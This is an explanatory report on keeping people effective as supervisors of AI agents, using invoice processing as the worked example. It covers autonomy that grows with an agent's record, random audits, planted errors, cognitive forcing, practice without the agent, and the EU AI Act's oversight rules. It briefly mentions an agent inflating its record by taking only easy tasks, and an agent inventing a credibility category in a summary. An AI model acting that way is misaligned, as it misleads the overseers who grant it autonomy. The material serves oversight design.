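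A firm can then give the agent more freedom as its record improves. Tomašev and colleagues propose capping the value of transactions and requiring supervision for an agent with a poor record, and relaxing both for one with a good record. If the record suddenly worsened, the system would cancel the agent's permissions. They warn that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. A firm can also overrate an agent by trusting it with large payments because it handled small ones well.

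Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy. They first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with long experience. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Hedwig scores each action it proposes on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In one demonstration, an action that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later, and one below 0.20 waited for the developer. Each approval or refusal changes the weights of the features. Fixed limits, such as a folder the agent must never edit, apply whatever the score.

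Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in all, and compared it with Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written rules. They simulated a cautious developer and a permissive one, and another AI model judged which changes needed a check-in.

| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Check-ins by Hedwig | Check-ins by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
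| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig flagged everything the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. The test shows little more than that the mechanism works as designed, because each system ran only once, the developers' past decisions were invented, and no real developer took part.

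The bigger worry is that Hedwig learns from approvals. In the test, it took a developer's approval of at least 90% of its actions as a sign that they wanted fewer interruptions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so many of them would probably meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. An agent that learns from careless approvals will ask less often and give the user even less reason to read. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether a change is reversible. A record of mistakes found in audits would be a safer basis for widening autonomy than a record of approvals.

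### Random audits and planted errors

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends that people who delegate routine work review at least a sample of the output. The sample should be random, because a supervisor who picks the cases herself will tend to pick those that already look suspicious and learn nothing about the others. If she audits 20 of an agent's 200 invoices each working day, she checks about 400 a month. If she finds no errors in a month, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.75%. But an agent that gets 0.5% of invoices wrong would still get through a month's audit without a detected error 13% of the time, so one month without errors is weak evidence of reliability.

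An audit shows how well an agent performs only if the auditor is alert. The firm can check this by planting errors in the agent's output and counting how many the auditor catches. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest testing the agent, for instance by deleting a file and asking the agent to summarise it, to see whether it reports that it can't.

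Planting dangerous commands can reveal a serious problem, as in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused only 13.6% of them. It is less clear whether this also makes people more alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of silent defects, participants fixed more defects in the second round, after learning how their earlier solutions had done. In a smaller, earlier study, 12 users accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect. These findings suggest that supervisors need to hear about a missed error soon after missing it.

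Planted errors might help only if they are frequent enough to change what the supervisor expects. In experiments on rare targets, people who learned after each trial whether they were right became even more reluctant to report a target. Two planted errors a day among 200 invoices would raise the share of wrong ones from 0.5% to only 1.5%, so errors would still be rare.

Planting two faulty invoices a day would still give a usable measurement. After a month the firm has 40 results. If the supervisor caught 28 of them, her catch rate is 70%, give or take 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an attentive supervisor from one who approves invoices without checking them, but not to rank two colleagues. The rate is only valid if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and supervisors may learn to recognise the planted ones. The software has to withdraw every planted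 invoice before payment, or the firm will lose money on the test.

The review software's records contain signs of lost attention that are easier to collect. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer may no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, since a reviewer also speeds up as she gets better at the job. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance. Staff who know that managers count their review minutes can also leave invoices open while they do something else.

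### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A supervisor who writes down her own answer before seeing the agent's can compare the two. This guards against anchoring, the pull of a number or opinion that someone sees before forming their own. It also leaves a record, so the firm can review the disagreements and count how often the supervisor was right.

Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they continue. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the evidence. In experiments with single decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than showing people an explanation of the AI's answer. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But three versions of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging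 whether psychiatric patients might become violent, especially among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard.

An agent's plan contains too many decisions for a person to write down her own version of each one in advance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested short questions about the plan instead. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

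The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking only one. But participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a firm that chooses by staff preference could pick the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues studied short writing tasks in which the questions were still fresh, so their results don't show whether a supervisor would still think about the hundredth such question. Still, asking the analyst what the step "classify unusual items" assumes might well draw her attention to the legal settlement.

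Forcing measures take time and have two other drawbacks. They can make people stick to their own answer, which helps supervisors who trust the agent too much but hurts those who already trust it too little, like the radiologists who gave accurate predictions too little weight. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people found the most effective measures the most frustrating. A developer who adds them to an agent may lose customers to a rival whose product is less frustrating, while the benefit goes to the customer's firm and the people its mistakes would have harmed. Firms that want these measures will probably have to ask for them or add them themselves.

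Tomašev and colleagues propose adjusting friction to the situation. Routine actions would go ahead without interruption, and the system would ask for a written justification when an action is critical or uncertain. This is sensible but depends on the system recognising which situations are uncertain. In the fruit fly analysis, the agent used one fly to represent all the others and gave no sign that it considered this doubtful.

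### Regular work without the agent

Forcing questions keep a supervisor thinking about the agent's answer, while regular work without the agent gives her practice at producing her own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, or alternate between doing it with and without assistance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the system could occasionally give a person a task it doesn't need her to do, to maintain her skill.

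Aviation is the main precedent for practising skills that automation has taken over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, because pilots who rely on the autopilot get little practice. The 747 pilots had more trouble with the thinking tasks than with handling the aircraft, so practice should concentrate on the thinking. An analyst, for example, should practise explaining why a total doesn't match more often than copying figures.

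It is unclear how much practice is enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did some colonoscopies without AI, so keeping part of the work unassisted may not be enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with its default settings, someone who does a twentieth of her tasks by hand ends up with a skill of about 0.03 out of 1. However, the model treats all practice alike, and an hour on the hardest cases with feedback should teach more than an hour on typical ones.

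If an invoice takes six minutes by hand, someone who does ten a day spends an hour that the agent would have saved. Some of that time is offset if the ten are chosen at random and she records her own results before seeing the agent's. She gets practice, and comparing the two sets of results gives the firm a random audit. Where they disagree, a colleague can look into which was wrong.

That hour is hard to protect. Managers who measure output will see ten invoices that took far longer than the rest, and a busy department will drop the practice in the weeks when it most needs people who know the work. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that reward volume. If a firm keeps them, its staff will probably do the practice quickly and badly.

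### Work that juniors can learn from

Regular practice preserves skills that people already have, but juniors still need to acquire them. Weiss explicitly assumes an expert user who can judge the output, so his advice doesn't directly apply to novices. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that tracks each junior's progress and gives her tasks slightly beyond her current ability. The agent would supply templates at first and withdraw them as she improves. They prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work.

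Nobody appears to have tested such a system in a workplace, but its design fits the evidence that people learn more when AI gives them hints or feedback than when it gives them the answers.

The employer bears the cost of training juniors on work an agent could do. Suppose an agent reconciles an account for $1. A junior takes three hours at $30 an hour and needs an hour from a senior at $80, so the same reconciliation costs $170, or $169 more. If the junior leaves for a rival after 50 reconciliations, the rival benefits from nearly $8,500 of training that the first employer paid for.

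Simulated work can lower the cost of training. A firm could give juniors last year's invoices, including every error it eventually found, and tell them immediately what they missed. The exercise can include many errors even if they are rare in the firm, and missing one doesn't lead to a wrong payment. A professional body could also build one set of cases for all its members and spread the cost among them. However, trainees who open an exercise on faulty invoices know there are faults to find. They learn to explain an error once they suspect it, but get less practice at becoming suspicious during routine work.

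### AI reviewers that choose what a person reads

A second AI model or an ordinary program can check much of an agent's work more cheaply than a person can, but this changes what the person has to do. Suppose an agent processes 200 invoices a day and gets one wrong, and an automatic reviewer catches 80% of these errors. If the reviewer corrects them and passes all 200 invoices on, the person has to find, on average, one error in 1,000 invoices. People are bad at finding errors this rare, and the person will probably stop looking.

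If the reviewer instead flags ten invoices a day for her, and these include 80% of the errors, then 8% of the invoices she reads contain errors. She reads a twentieth as much and has a better reason to stay alert. The other 190 invoices still contain about one error a week, and nobody would otherwise read them, so the firm needs the random sample to find out whether the reviewer consistently misses certain kinds of error.

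People can also improve the automatic checks. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), an agent wrote a nightly summary of sources and marked how credible each one was. While reading a routine summary, the operator noticed that the agent had invented a credibility category and given a social-media source a higher rating than it deserved. The automatic checks had missed both. The team turned the finding into a new check, which flagged exactly those two faults when run on the same summary.

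The operator later helped catch a subtler problem. All the sources in the summary came from August, and the designers had convinced themselves that this was intended. After a person looked at the summary again, the designers changed the design, and a program now raises an alarm if the sources cover fewer than three months or if more than 80% come from one month. This is the developers' own account of one system, so it can't show how many faults the operator missed. It does show a good use of a person's time, because once she catches an error, a program can check for it and people no longer have to.

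Automatic checks, however, reduce the practice that supervisors get. Each new check removes a kind of error from their work, usually one that a beginner could have learned from. After a few years, the only errors left for people to find may be those that no one has thought of, and the people looking for them will have handled few errors of any kind. A firm can keep the most useful of the errors that checks now catch as training cases, which takes little effort because it already has the answers.

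### Who answers for the mistakes

These remedies also affect who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the company or the technology. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of agents just to absorb liability. The banker who had to explain loan refusals he couldn't overturn was close to this position.

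An approver with every right to refuse can still be blamed for errors she had no time to catch. Suppose she has an hour to sign off 200 invoices. If checking one properly takes six minutes, she can check only ten. Her signature on the other 190 lets a supplier or an auditor blame her but provides almost no protection against error. A firm that wants her to answer for those invoices should give her the information, time and authority to stop them. Otherwise, whoever decided that nobody would check them should answer for the result.

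For long chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and get new authority from a person. In practice a company would have to guarantee the agent's promise, since an agent has no money of its own. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves the work shouldn't benefit from its approval.

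Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires that they can interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Firms that use high-risk systems must make sure their overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

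These requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because lawmakers fixed the dates instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards. A system already on the market when its date arrives falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities.

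Article 14 therefore wouldn't yet help a European banker who is blamed for an AI system's errors that she had little power to prevent. When it does apply, its list of abilities won't include catching any particular share of errors. Unless regulators ask for evidence that the human approver uses the listed abilities, a firm could comply with a stop button, a training course and an approver who has 18 seconds per invoice. One way to provide that evidence would be to plant errors and record whether she catches them.

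### A design for paying invoices

Paying suppliers falls outside the areas that make a stand-alone system high-risk, so a firm that hands this work to agents can mostly design its own supervision. Suppose it receives 200 invoices a day, which would take a person 20 hours to process by hand, and its agent gets one of them wrong. The design below is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

| Step | What the AI does | What a person does | Time per day |
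|---|---|---|---|
| Read each invoice | Extracts the supplier, amount and account. A program looks for duplicates and wrong totals | Nothing | None |
| Match it to the order and delivery | Matches all 200. A second AI model flags ten doubtful ones | Reviews the ten, plus two planted errors | 60 minutes |
| Check the matching | Hides its results for ten random invoices | A junior processes the ten by hand, then compares | 60 minutes |
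| Change a supplier's bank details | Has no permission to do this | Phones the supplier on a number already on file | 15 minutes |
| Decide on payments above $5,000 | Recommends payment or refusal, but only after the person has decided | Writes down a decision on five invoices, then reads the recommendation | 50 minutes |
| Pay | Pays smaller amounts to known accounts after a one-day wait | Can cancel during the wait | None |

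The people spend 185 minutes a day, slightly less than it would take to glance at all 200 invoices for a minute each. If the second model flags 80% of the errors and the reviewer catches 90% of those, about one error gets through every four days, compared with one every two days if a one-minute glance caught half of the errors. The design also sends the large payments to a person, so the errors that remain are mostly small. The estimate depends heavily on the 80% figure, which the firm won't know until it has run the random sample for some months.

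Each remedy is used where it causes the least inconvenience relative to the harm it prevents. The agent can't change bank details at all, because a fraudster could use such a change to redirect a payment, and the money would be hard to recover. The one-day wait leaves time to reverse ordinary payments and causes almost no inconvenience, because suppliers rarely need their money the same day. Recording a decision first would be far too slow for 200 invoices but is practical for five.

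The junior's ten invoices will contain an error only about once every 20 working days. Working through them is enough to learn how invoices, orders and deliveries fit together, but it is poor training in finding mistakes. The firm should therefore add a monthly exercise with old invoices whose errors it has already found. A senior colleague settles any disagreement between the junior and the agent and explains the decision to the junior, which also gives the senior some practice.

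Before the firm raises the agent's limit from $5,000 to $10,000, it should look only at the agent's record on invoices in that range. If two arrive each day and the agent makes no mistakes for 75 working days, the firm will have 150 clean results, enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. Tens of thousands of correct payments for stationery would be much weaker evidence of that rate. People record their decisions on these invoices before seeing the agent's recommendations, so the firm can build this record by comparing the two.

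The finance manager who set the $5,000 limit is responsible for the payments below it that nobody reviews. The people who decide on larger payments are responsible for those, and they sign off only invoices they have had time to check. The buyer who ordered the goods should not be one of them, because the buyer wants the supplier paid.

If the agent is unavailable, one person who has kept in practice can process about 80 invoices in a working day. The firm should decide in advance which suppliers it would pay first.
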